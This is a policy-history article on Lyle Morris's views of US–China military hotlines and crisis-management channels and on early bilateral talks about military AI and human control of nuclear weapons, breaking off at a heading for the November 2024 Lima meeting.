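# Lyle Morris on US–China military dialogue and the risks of military AI

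## Morris's career and the US–China military channels up to 2021

Lyle J. Morris is an American analyst of the Chinese military and Asia-Pacific security. He is a senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis. Since 2022 he has written and spoken about how the United States and China communicate during incidents between their forces and, much less often, about the risks of military AI.

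American and Chinese ships and aircraft operate close together in the western Pacific, especially in the South China Sea and around Taiwan. In 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided. Since the late 1990s the two governments have set up telephone lines, regular meetings and written rules to keep such accidents from leading to war. In most of these channels, the Americans deal with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. By 2021 there were six main channels, and Morris had spent two years in the Pentagon office responsible for several of them.

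### Morris's working life

Morris lived in Beijing for four years, according to the Asia Society's *Lyle J. Morris* page. He studied Mandarin at Tsinghua University, then worked in the city for the advertising firm Dentsu and the journal China Economist. He holds a master's degree in international affairs from Columbia University. From 2011 to 2022 he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, where he led projects on Chinese military modernisation and Asia-Pacific security.

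RAND's *Lyle J. Morris* page lists 34 publications, including *Emerging Trends in China's Development of Unmanned Systems* (2015), *China's Evolving Nuclear Deterrent* (2017) and *Blunt Defenders of Sovereignty* (2017), which is about the coast guards of East and Southeast Asia. AI appears in none of the titles. The closest is the 2015 work, which covers drones and other craft without a crew.

During his time at RAND, Morris served from 2019 to 2021 as Country Director for China in the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. He advised on relations with the PLA and on maritime security in the Indo-Pacific, and received the office's Medal for Exceptional Public Service.

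That posting is the main reason to give weight to what he says about the channels. He knew them as a working official, and he could already read the Chinese military literature in which PLA authors explain what they think a crisis is. But he saw the channels from the American side, during a period of reduced contact. In *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, Haenle (2021) counts 41 exchanges between the two militaries in 2014 and fewer than 20 a year under President Trump. Haenle had handled China policy at the White House under two earlier presidents.

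### Some terms

Crisis communications are the messages that two governments or militaries exchange during an incident or confrontation. Crisis management is the wider effort to prevent, steer and end a crisis, which includes communication. *Avoiding the Abyss*, a Quincy Institute paper on US–China crisis management, gives a common three-part definition of "crisis": leaders see a threat to basic values or interests, they believe they have limited time to respond, and the chance of fighting or a serious rupture has risen.

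A confidence-building measure is a step two militaries take to lower the risk of war by mistake, such as giving advance notice, exchanging information or agreeing on how to behave. One example is the video meeting on 30 November 2021 between American defence officials and Chinese officials about the Pentagon's new annual report on the Chinese military. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. and PRC Hold Working Level Meeting on DoD 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the meeting as a way to build understanding and keep channels open.

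Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which leaders decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. China's older long-range missiles used liquid fuel, and crews needed several hours to prepare one in a fixed position. In the 2000s the PLA began replacing them with solid-fuelled missiles on road vehicles. These are harder to destroy, but the leadership has to stay in contact with moving launchers. Patterson (2008), in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, reported the Pentagon's view that the change would create new command and control problems for Beijing.

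Keeping a human in the loop means requiring that a person, not a machine, make a given decision. If warning software detects what looks like an incoming missile, it may raise the alarm and even propose a response, but a person must give the order to fire.

### The presidential hotline

The model for all such lines is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States proposed it in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the two governments signed an agreement the following June, according to the Stanley Center (2020). It opened on 30 August 1963 and sent written text by teletype, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), which includes a history of the US–China channels, notes that Washington and Moscow went on to use their hotline dozens of times.

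President Clinton announced a similar link with Beijing, this one for voice, at a press conference with President Jiang Zemin in October 1997 (The White House, *President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin Joint Press Conference*, 1997). The foreign ministers signed the agreement during Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's visit of 29 April to 1 May 1998, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the first call to 25 May. India had just tested nuclear weapons, and Clinton and Jiang talked about South Asia for 40 minutes, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* reported at the time.

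Only the two leaders speak on this line, and they have used it outside emergencies. In October 1999, Jiang and Clinton used it to discuss the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

### The Defense Telephone Link

The line between the two defence ministries took longer. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s. President George W. Bush raised it with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, and negotiators reached a formal agreement in Shanghai in February 2008. That April Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first test call, to the Chinese defence minister, Liang Guanglie. Baker (2008), in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, reports that Gates congratulated Liang on his recent promotion. Officials first used the line operationally in May, around the time of the Sichuan earthquake, according to Garamone (2008), in *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military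 Contacts With China*. In 2015 the two sides added video.

The rules for placing a call are in an annex on crisis notification that the USC U.S.-China Institute, a research centre at the University of Southern California, has published. In normal times it works like this:

- The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal with 48 hours' notice. It names the caller and the person it wants to reach, and gives the reason, a time and an alternative time.
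- The other side answers yes or no, in writing, within 24 hours.
- If the two cannot agree on a time, either may put forward a more junior official.
- Once a year officials go over all the calls that either side proposed, including the circumstances of each.

Calls are normally arranged in advance, but in a crisis either side may request one without notice. If the person requested is unavailable, someone else may take the call. Participation is voluntary even in a crisis, so a defence secretary cannot count on reaching the Chinese minister. Haenle adds that the officials on the line do not always have authority to negotiate for their governments.

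In Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer*, Morris and the US Army colonel Kyle Marcrum wrote in 2022 that the two sides used the link regularly, but only for routine business. Freeman and McFarland, however, describe its use in a crisis in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military confrontation before the US election. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no confrontation was coming. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to unofficial go-betweens, who had passed the Chinese worries on to the American defence establishment.

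If their account is right, "only routine" is too strong, and the exception happened while Morris was at the Pentagon. But it is one case in the link's first twelve years, and Beijing wanted to hear from Washington at the time.

### Maritime safety talks

The remaining channels operate at lower levels of the two hierarchies. In *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management*, Zhang (2025), a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, describes the existing mechanisms as mostly tactical and technical, and vulnerable to shifts in the political mood. The Quincy Institute makes a similar criticism, likening the military agreements to rules of the road because they contain little about how national leaders would think or act in a serious confrontation.

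The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement is the clearest case of a tactical channel. Defence Secretary William Cohen and General Chi Haotian, the Chinese defence minister, signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), an admiral or general leads each delegation to a yearly meeting of two or three days, and the countries take turns as host. Suggested topics include search and rescue, how ships should signal when they meet, and how to interpret the rules of navigation. Specialists can study a question in working groups between the annual meetings, and either side can propose a special meeting on a particular concern. The details stay confidential, apart from an agreed summary. Officers discuss incidents afterwards, and the agreement does not provide for talks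 while one is under way.

Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, writes that the agreement was "essentially moribund" until Xi Jinping came to power in late 2012, and that the new encounter rules of 2014 gave the meetings something to work on.

The revival did not last. The PLA stayed away from the session planned for 14–16 December 2020, which the two sides had agreed to hold by video because of the pandemic. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a ‘No-Show’ for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020) gives the American account and quotes the command's leader, Admiral Phil Davidson, who called the absence "another example that China does not honor its agreements". Davidson also urged the PLA to treat the meeting as "an operational safety dialogue", which suggests that the two sides had disagreed about the agenda.

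### The two memoranda of 2014

In November 2014, around a summit between President Obama and Xi, the defence ministries signed two memoranda of understanding. Neither is binding.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) covers what the two sides tell each other in advance, and it originally had two annexes. Under the first, each side briefs the other on new strategy papers, official reports and major speeches, and can ask to meet the people who wrote them. The November 2021 briefing was of this kind. Under the second, each side invites the other, in writing and at least eight weeks ahead, to send observers to its exercises. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Morris later worked, manages this for the American side, and the Chinese defence ministry's foreign affairs office does so for the Chinese side. Colonels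 or civilians of similar rank meet once a year to review the notices, and neither side may share their content with a third party without written consent.

A news summary on the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command site reported that Washington gave priority to a system for announcing ballistic missile launches, but neither of the two original annexes provides for one.

The other memorandum covers how crews should behave when they meet. According to the same summary, China had long resisted such an agreement because it would make the relationship look like the Cold War one between Washington and Moscow. The first version dealt with ships. The two ministries added rules for aircraft in September 2015, signing in Beijing on the 15th and in Washington on the 18th, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015).

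Pilots and ships' officers use this channel to talk by radio. Under the air rules Glaser describes, crews identify themselves and announce their manoeuvres in English on the international distress frequencies. A pilot who intercepts another aircraft is responsible for keeping a safe distance, and the other pilot should avoid reckless moves. Crews should not point lasers in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment, and they should avoid bad language and rude gestures. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) treats the clause on language and gestures as rather funny.

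Glaser points out that the rules give no figure for a safe distance and do not cover emergency landings, which had been the point of dispute in 2001, when the damaged American plane landed on a Chinese island. More importantly, The Diplomat quotes the rules as applying only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", so a commander who thinks the mission comes first can set them aside. Glaser still judged the agreement a milestone and noted that dangerous intercepts had become less frequent over the previous year. But on 15 September 2015, the day of the signing in Beijing, a Chinese fighter came within 500 feet of an American reconnaissance plane.

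### Policy talks and the first Crisis Communications Working Group

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks are a yearly meeting where the officials who run the defence relationship day to day review it as a whole. The notification memorandum makes its own annual review part of these talks. The U.S. Department of Defense (2020) reported on the 15th round, held in Beijing on 14 January 2020. Chad Sbragia, the deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, co-chaired it with Major General Huang Xueping of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation. Sbragia's team included people from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Indo-Pacific Command and the Beijing embassy. The department did not name them, so its account does not show whether Morris attended.

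The Crisis Communications Working Group, the last of the six channels, dates from the election scare of autumn 2020. Defence officials of the two countries spoke by telephone on 20 October, and the group began a two-day video conference eight days later. Reuters reported that the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, was meanwhile denying a story about a possible American drone attack. The Pentagon called the video conference the group's first meeting, although the Quincy Institute lists the group under 2019.

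The Pentagon described the working group's subject as "concepts of crisis communications, crisis prevention, and crisis management", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US, China launch first crisis communication working group during 2-day meet* (2020). The Chinese defence ministry spoke of a conference on risk management, according to Zhang (2020) in *Chinese and US militaries agree to enhance dialogue, manage differences*. The group was therefore a place to compare ideas and did not add a new telephone line. In 2022, Morris argued against adding another hotline and wanted to bring this group back instead.

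It had lapsed quickly. Haenle wrote in August 2021 that, on the public record, American and Chinese defence officials had not met to discuss crisis management for more than nine months. By then President Biden's defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had reportedly tried three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the commission that commands the PLA. Chinese media complained that Austin should have approached the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, instead. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's readout (2021), the policy talks resumed by secure video on 28 September 2021, some twenty months after the previous round. Huang again chaired for the Chinese side, and Michael Chase now held Sbragia's old post.

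## 2022: why Morris argued against another hotline

By 2022 the Biden administration wanted more telephone lines to Beijing, as "guardrails" against escalation. Austin first spoke to a Chinese counterpart in April. When he met Wei Fenghe in Singapore in June, he reportedly urged the PLA to take a more active part in crisis communications. On 27 July, Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, published a response by Morris, then at RAND, and Marcrum, then a student at the US Army War College. They called the wish for another hotline well-intentioned but advised against it.

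### The case against a new line

Their argument has four steps:

1. American officials want a hotline so that the two forces can talk during a crisis, keep out of each other's way and calm the situation.
2. Chinese leaders treat communication as one instrument of crisis management, which for them includes turning a crisis to their advantage. They use a hotline to signal resolve, assign blame and stall until they are in a stronger position to negotiate.
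3. PLA officers may not speak to a foreign military during a crisis until civilian party leaders have approved their talking points. Another telephone would not speed up the approval.
4. A new line would therefore give Washington false hope that it could settle disputes faster.

They add that the PLA suspects the United States of wanting new channels as an excuse for provocative operations near waters China claims. They also quote Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, who said hotlines with China tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms".

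Stalling and waiting for approval look the same from Washington because nobody answers the phone in either case, but they call for different responses. If Chinese officials are holding out for leverage, the United States has a reason to show that delay will gain them nothing, whereas patience may be enough if they are waiting for instructions. Morris and Marcrum think both happen, but they do not explain how an American official could tell one from the other.

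International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), which came out two months before the article and draws on interviews in both countries, gives good support to the point about approval. It reports that an American official's request for a call on the Defense Telephone Link goes to an intermediary body under the commission that commands the PLA, not to the counterpart's own office, and that this body must approve it. Crisis Group also suggests that Chinese officials may stay silent because they believe that the side that calls first accepts responsibility, so the injured party should wait.

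### The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*

To assess Chinese intentions, Morris and Marcrum rely mainly on the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University. They draw on three passages from its chapter on preventing and handling military crises.

One passage defines smart crisis management as avoiding unfavourable crises rather than stepping in after they break out. Morris and Marcrum take this to mean that the United States must remove the cause, since the PLA blames crises on American military activity near China. The sentence they quote does not name the United States, but Chinese experts told International Crisis Group much the same thing, with one saying, "Don't come, and then it will be safe."

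Another passage, on communication during a crisis, advises the PLA to balance "concealed intentions" against the need to pass on information, and to choose the channel, timing and amount carefully. Morris and Marcrum conclude that the PLA may refuse to talk for fear of giving something away. Their conclusion goes further than the passage, which also calls for "necessary information transparency". An officer who followed this advice would tell the Americans some things and withhold others.

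The last and harshest passage recommends military coercion and, if deterrence does not make the enemy yield, fighting a small battle to prevent a larger one. Morris and Marcrum connect this with Xi's phrase about using a small war to deter a large war. They infer that Beijing may use the threat of escalation to make Washington back down.

David Santoro, the president of Pacific Forum, read more of the same chapter for a conference volume by Holliday, Logan and colleagues (2023), *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict*, and found milder advice too. The textbook calls crisis handling "essentially the art of compromise", stresses keeping up communication between the parties, and tells the military to serve political needs. It lists four ways to handle a crisis: lead it, influence it, stop it or set it aside. But immediately after the line about compromise, it claims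 that the best compromise is reached through "fierce gaming". Santoro concludes that Chinese leaders mainly want to win a crisis and that reducing the risk of escalation comes second. His conclusion is close to that of Morris and Marcrum, although they chose the tougher passages.

Chinese civilian scholars are more divided. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow discuss two who considered the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis a success because they believed a show of force, including missile tests near Taiwan's ports, had deterred Washington and Taipei. But one of them, Zhang Tuosheng, called in 2021 for more channels, rules and confidence-building measures with the United States. Wuthnow, who works at the US National Defense University, doubts that senior PLA officers share such views.

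### The three proposals

Most of what Morris and Marcrum recommend is work that Washington could do without China.

They want American policymakers to treat crisis management as a type of deterrence. In their view, officials now treat communication as a way to reach de-escalation. Using the standard military planning scheme of ends, ways and means, they would make communication the means, crisis management the way and deterrence the end. This would fit the 2022 National Defense Strategy, in which two of the four priorities concerned deterrence. American officials who called Beijing would then be showing that the United States will not give in to pressure, "instead of trying to resolve the problem".

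Morris and Marcrum also want the US government to fix its own decision process. The National Security Council would be the natural body to coordinate the Indo-Pacific Command, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the State Department and the Beijing embassy, but it may not have enough staff. They propose a clear chain of command, named points of contact in each agency and prepared options for public statements, all of which officials would rehearse and stress-test. The American definition of crisis management that they quote comes from a manual on military support for civil authorities and is about terrorism, so it would be of little use in a confrontation at sea.

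Finally, they want the two countries to discuss what each means by "crisis" and "crisis management". The Crisis Communications Working Group, which had met only once, should resume, perhaps as the "Crisis Management Working Group". It should spend less time on methods of communication and more on preventing and de-escalating crises.

That last aim is in tension with the first proposal, because Morris and Marcrum tell American officials to stop thinking of crisis management as a tool for de-escalation, but then make de-escalation a main subject of the talks with China. The two are compatible if deterrence is meant to guide American conduct during a crisis and the working group is meant for calmer times, but Morris and Marcrum do not say this explicitly.

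The new name would be a partial concession to the Chinese position. Chinese officials have long wanted to discuss the causes of crises, by which they mean American operations near China and support for Taiwan. This concession would have a drawback. Crisis Group says disputes over whether to put such policy questions on the agenda have taken up much of the time at the maritime safety talks, where the two sides have made little progress on defining a safe encounter.

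### Two cases in their favour

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Pacific Forum reports that Chinese officials answered no calls for 24 hours, and quotes John Keefe, who then worked at the US embassy in Beijing, on "the day of phone calls not returned". Crisis Group, which also cites Keefe, gives 12 hours and adds that the officials who did answer supplied no information. Freeman and McFarland write that the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. By either figure, the Americans could get no information from Beijing when they most needed it.

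However, neither president used the hotline between them, so the collision does not show that Jiang would have refused a call on it. Morris and Marcrum leave out better evidence from May 1999. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Clinton asked to speak to Jiang, who did not take the call until about a week later.

The collision also supports their concern about public statements. The US Pacific Command announced it before officials knew all the facts, and the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo, whom Crisis Group cites, thought the announcement had made quiet diplomacy impossible for Beijing. Neither government insisted on deciding who had caused the collision. They settled the matter with a letter in which the Americans said they were "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. China released the crew, and returned the plane three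 months after the collision.

In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Morris and Marcrum write that the two sides apparently did not use the Defense Telephone Link. This alone is weak evidence, because they do not say whether Washington tried to use it. Freeman and McFarland add the more useful detail that the Chinese ship confirmed receiving American radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. Another line would have added nothing, because the Americans had already reached the ship.

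Events soon after the article also fitted its argument. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither Austin nor Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart. In February 2023 Wei refused a call from Austin after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese defence ministry said this was because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

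### Autumn 2020

The main evidence against Morris and Marcrum's argument is the election scare of 2020. They do not mention it, although Morris was at the Pentagon at the time and the department had publicly described Milley's calls in 2021.

Crisis Group gives the fullest account. From July 2020, talk spread in Beijing of an "October surprise", an American attack on Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands. A retired Chinese officer wrote in a popular article that Trump was "very likely" to provoke a conflict there to secure re-election. He cited consulate closures in both countries, a harder American line on the South China Sea and American reconnaissance flights. Sbragia told Crisis Group that Chinese anxieties "had gone off the rails" by mid-October. He and Milley each used the Defense Telephone Link to tell their counterparts that no attack was coming, and Chinese officials replied that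 the information was extremely important. On 29 October a Chinese defence spokesperson said publicly that the United States had "no intention of creating a military crisis with China".

The link was also used before that. The Pentagon reported two high-level calls on it in 2017, three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020.

Accounts differ on which side contacted the other first. According to Crisis Group, American officials noticed alarm in Chinese statements, state media and military drills, and then called. Santoro writes that Chinese officials made the first contact, seeking reassurance, and he places the feared crisis in the Taiwan Strait. If he is right, Beijing used a channel when it was frightened, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wants hotlines only for manipulation.

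Freeman and McFarland compare the 2020 scare with the 2023 balloon incident. In 2020 Chinese leaders thought an attack might be imminent and wanted to know what the Americans intended, which was not the case in 2023. There was also no accident in 2020 to blame anyone for. Morris and Marcrum's argument therefore holds up best for the period after an incident, especially one in which Beijing considers itself wronged, and is much weaker for the period before, when a call can correct a mistaken fear. Crisis Group similarly expects little from the link once a crisis has begun but considers its role in prevention significant.

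### Those who want better channels

Crisis Group agrees with Morris and Marcrum about new hotlines. It thinks that efforts to create them would probably fail, and that tight control from the top in Beijing would limit their use in a crisis anyway. But it suggests improving the existing link by cutting the notice a caller must give from 48 hours to 24, and the time allowed for a reply from 24 hours to 12. It also wants the working group to meet again and run joint simulations. A later article on China-US Focus also calls for shorter lead times, and for using the hotlines before and during a crisis.

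One exercise it describes shows why a working telephone is not enough. American and Chinese experts played out a scenario in which the PLA had shot down an American reconnaissance plane during a live-fire drill. The organisers told only the Chinese team that it was an accident. The Chinese team called but gave few details because they assumed the Americans already knew the cause. The Americans thought the Chinese team was hiding something and wondered whether the PLA had fired on purpose. The Chinese team said it was an accident only when the Americans asked directly.

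Michael Swaine, who has helped run such simulations for more than 15 years, wants much more than Crisis Group does. In his 2024 paper for the Quincy Institute, he proposes voluntary guidelines endorsed by both governments, a joint crisis manual with a glossary of the terms leaders use, and a procedure for exchanging basic facts, such as the time, place and casualties, after an accident. He would also set up a "non-conversation" channel, in which a few trusted people close to each government could speak frankly without committing anyone. He does want another line, a 24-hour link between operational commands such as the US Indo-Pacific Command and the PLA's joint staff.

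Swaine interprets Chinese silence differently from Morris and Marcrum. In his manual for American officials, the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (current to August 2026), he warns them not to assume that an unanswered call is hostile. Chinese leaders respond only after they have decided what caused the crisis, what line to take and what outcome they want. Pushing early for a call between the presidents can even do harm, by forcing the Chinese leader to take a rigid stand before his government has settled its position.

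Freeman and McFarland would address the problem of approval with a text-based line, an idea they take from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl. A junior Chinese official could confirm that a message had arrived without making a formal reply, and the leadership would have time to read it. Nobody has tried this between Washington and Beijing, but it weakens the argument that another line could not help, because that argument applies mainly to voice calls.

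Santoro takes a middle position. He uses several of the same cases as Morris and Marcrum and is nearly as pessimistic, but in the version of his chapter that Asia Times published, he advises Washington to keep trying, with modest hopes. He thinks more communication between operational commands would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because leaders in Beijing make the decisions. The United States could at least use the channels to convey its decisions or its resolve. He also wants more unofficial talks between scholars, especially on nuclear crises.

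### Can a show of resolve make a crisis worse?

Santoro agrees with Morris and Marcrum that one use for a hotline is to tell Beijing that the United States will stand firm. Santoro cites research that found China has tended to de-escalate once it saw an acute risk of confrontation with the United States, an American ally or another country with a strong will to resist. If that pattern holds, a firm message could shorten a crisis.

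It can also do the opposite. During the 2001 standoff President George W. Bush publicly said he was unhappy with China's response. Chinese officials took this as a threat, according to Crisis Group, and Jiang replied in stronger terms. In 1996 the United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan to show resolve. That crisis ended peacefully, but Swaine reports that many analysts think China's weakness during it did much to speed up its later military build-up. He also warns of a "commitment trap", in which leaders make threats they cannot take back without losing face.

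A move meant to reassure can look like a threat. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a simulation from the 2010s about a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to lower tension. The Chinese team became deeply alarmed because it thought the carrier was now ideally placed to attack and harder to hit.

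That was a ship movement rather than a telephone call, so it could be taken as an argument for calling to explain. Swaine's 2024 paper gives this some support. He found that Chinese leaders are likely to consider a private statement from an American official more credible than any public one. But he also found that they tend to trust the movements of US forces over diplomatic messages, so a call would not cancel out what the carrier appeared to be doing.

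A private message of resolve is probably safer than a public one, since neither leader has an audience to satisfy, but much depends on what else the message contains. Swaine's manual describes the task as showing resolve without provoking the other side, and offering accommodation without looking weak. Morris and Marcrum's plan for using the channels covers only showing resolve. When Milley and Sbragia called in 2020, they described what American forces were not going to do.

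## 2023 and 2024: restored military talks and the first talks on AI

In August 2022, soon after Pacific Forum published Morris and Marcrum's article, Beijing responded to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cancelling the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, and communication between theatre commanders, who each run all of their country's forces in one region. China-US Focus reports that direct contact was minimal for the next sixteen months. Relations worsened further after the balloon incident of February 2023, according to The Diplomat's *The Resumption of China-US Military Dialogue and the Limits of the Thaw* (2024).

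The two governments also disagreed about US sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister. Beijing repeatedly said it would hold no meetings while the sanctions remained, and Washington replied that they did not prevent a meeting. Li and Austin did no more than shake hands briefly, according to Breaking Defense. By November 2023 the sanctions were no longer an obstacle, because Li had lost his post and China had not yet named a successor.

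### The Woodside summit

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed to resume high-level military communication, the policy talks and the maritime safety meetings, and to have theatre commanders speak by telephone. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) list the same measures, but the Chinese text adds the phrase "on the basis of equality and respect".

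Neither list includes the Crisis Communications Working Group, which Morris and Marcrum had wanted to bring back. The summit mostly restored what Beijing had cancelled fifteen months earlier.

On AI, the two presidents agreed only that their governments would hold talks, and Biden told reporters that experts would discuss "risk and safety issues". Neither readout mentions AI in nuclear command and control, although the South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) found experts doubtful about the word "ban". Neither country had shown willingness to accept a binding limit, and US law arguably stops a president from making such a commitment without Congress. An American official preparing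 the summit had also said he did not expect an agreement on AI.

### "Pretty low-hanging fruit"

After the summit, Morris, by then at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told New Scientist that limits on AI in nuclear command were "pretty low-hanging fruit". He said both countries agree that nuclear weapons should not be used and should be managed responsibly, and that they can also agree that a human in the loop is important for managing nuclear escalation.

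That is two sentences in a magazine news item, so it would be unfair to treat it as a full position. The claim that both sides agree nuclear weapons should not be used is only loosely true, since both keep the weapons to threaten their use. The point about a human in the loop is stronger, because no leader gains from letting software start a nuclear war and each is safer if the other keeps a person in charge. A promise would also have required little of either side. The Pentagon had already committed in October 2022 to human control over nuclear use, and Chinese experts' writings gave no sign of a hurry to automate nuclear systems.

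The opinion was common that week. Joe Wang, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, used the same phrase in speaking to Breaking Defense before the summit and said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". He expected conventional weapons to be "murkier".

But the same article contains evidence against both men's views. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 45 other countries had joined by November. The first version included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, based on a commitment Washington had made with Britain and France, but American diplomats later removed it. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official in charge of the declaration, said that many governments welcomed the promise but that the subject needed much more discussion, and she did not want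 it to become "a stumbling block". The supposedly easy subject had therefore already proved too hard to include in a voluntary declaration that Washington was offering mainly to friendly governments.

China had not joined the declaration. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged. If he is right, China could share the American declaration's aim and still reject the text.

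Morris does not seem to have commented publicly on the restored military talks, the Geneva meeting on AI or the Lima statement. Bates Gill, who heads the centre where Morris works, did comment on the military talks, saying of the Chinese in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi and Biden agreed on easy steps* (2023), "They've never taken it all that seriously in the past."

### The military meetings of 2024

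Military talks resumed in December 2023. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security thought relations between the two militaries were "likely still icy" and suspected that Beijing would use the talks as a bargaining chip because it knew Washington wanted them more (quoted in Razdan, 2023).

In January 2024 Michael Chase hosted a Chinese delegation at the Pentagon for the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. The two sides discussed a possible meeting between Austin and the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, according to the Macau Daily Times. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* reports that a Chinese spokesperson confirmed later that month that contacts had "steadily resumed", again "on the basis of equality and respect".

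Austin and Dong spoke by video on 16 April. It was the first direct talk between the two countries' defence chiefs in nearly two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For First Time Since 2022, Austin Talks to China's Defense Minister*. They met in person for over an hour in Singapore on 31 May. Austin said there that phone calls between commanders would resume "in the coming months", Teng and Abbugao (2024) reported.

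The call between theatre commanders took place on 9 September, almost ten months after the presidents had agreed on it. Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which is responsible for the South China Sea. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) described the call as a result of the Woodside summit. Both governments had spoken of restoring contact between theatre commanders, but The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* notes that the holders of these two posts had never spoken directly before. Paparo and Wu also met in person that month, at a conference of defence chiefs in Hawaii. At a Brookings (2024) event with Paparo, one of the hosts called the exchanges in Hawaii "respectful and cordial".

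The two sides held the policy talks again in September. Chase used them to press for the year's remaining meetings to go ahead, according to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command.

The Carnegie Endowment (March 2026) credited the restored channels with "improved crisis management". That is hard to confirm from the meetings, because officials had arranged them in advance and none was a response to a collision or a shooting. They therefore don't show whether Chinese officers would answer in an emergency, which was the main doubt about hotlines in 2022. One expert told the South China Morning Post (*Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues*, 2023) that people "shouldn't have great hopes" that the talks would remove the risk of miscalculation.

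These events give some support to Morris and Marcrum's claim that Beijing uses communication for leverage. China withdrew the channels to protest a political visit and restored them at a summit. But it then kept them open through a year of disputes over the Philippines and Taiwan, so leverage is probably not the whole explanation.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The AI talks that the presidents had promised took six months to arrange. In Beijing in April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold the first meeting. Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that American officials stressed shortly before the talks that US policies would not be up for negotiation.

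Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included officials from the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists no defence ministry on either side. Their absence limited what the meeting could do about nuclear command, because the armed forces would have to carry out any promise.

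Both governments called the talks constructive, but according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the Americans raised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese objected to US "restrictions and pressure". The Chinese complaint was about export controls. Washington was limiting China's access to the chips used to train AI models and considering controls on the models themselves.

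Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote a week later that neither side had expected a tangible outcome. He proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for the next round. Earlier that month, a State Department official had publicly urged China to match the commitment the United States made in 2022. Harjani thought the matter had become more urgent because China's arsenal was growing, and cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024, up from 410 a year before, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile.

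Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, has since confirmed that the meeting produced no significant results. But he adds in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

### Lima, 16 November 2024

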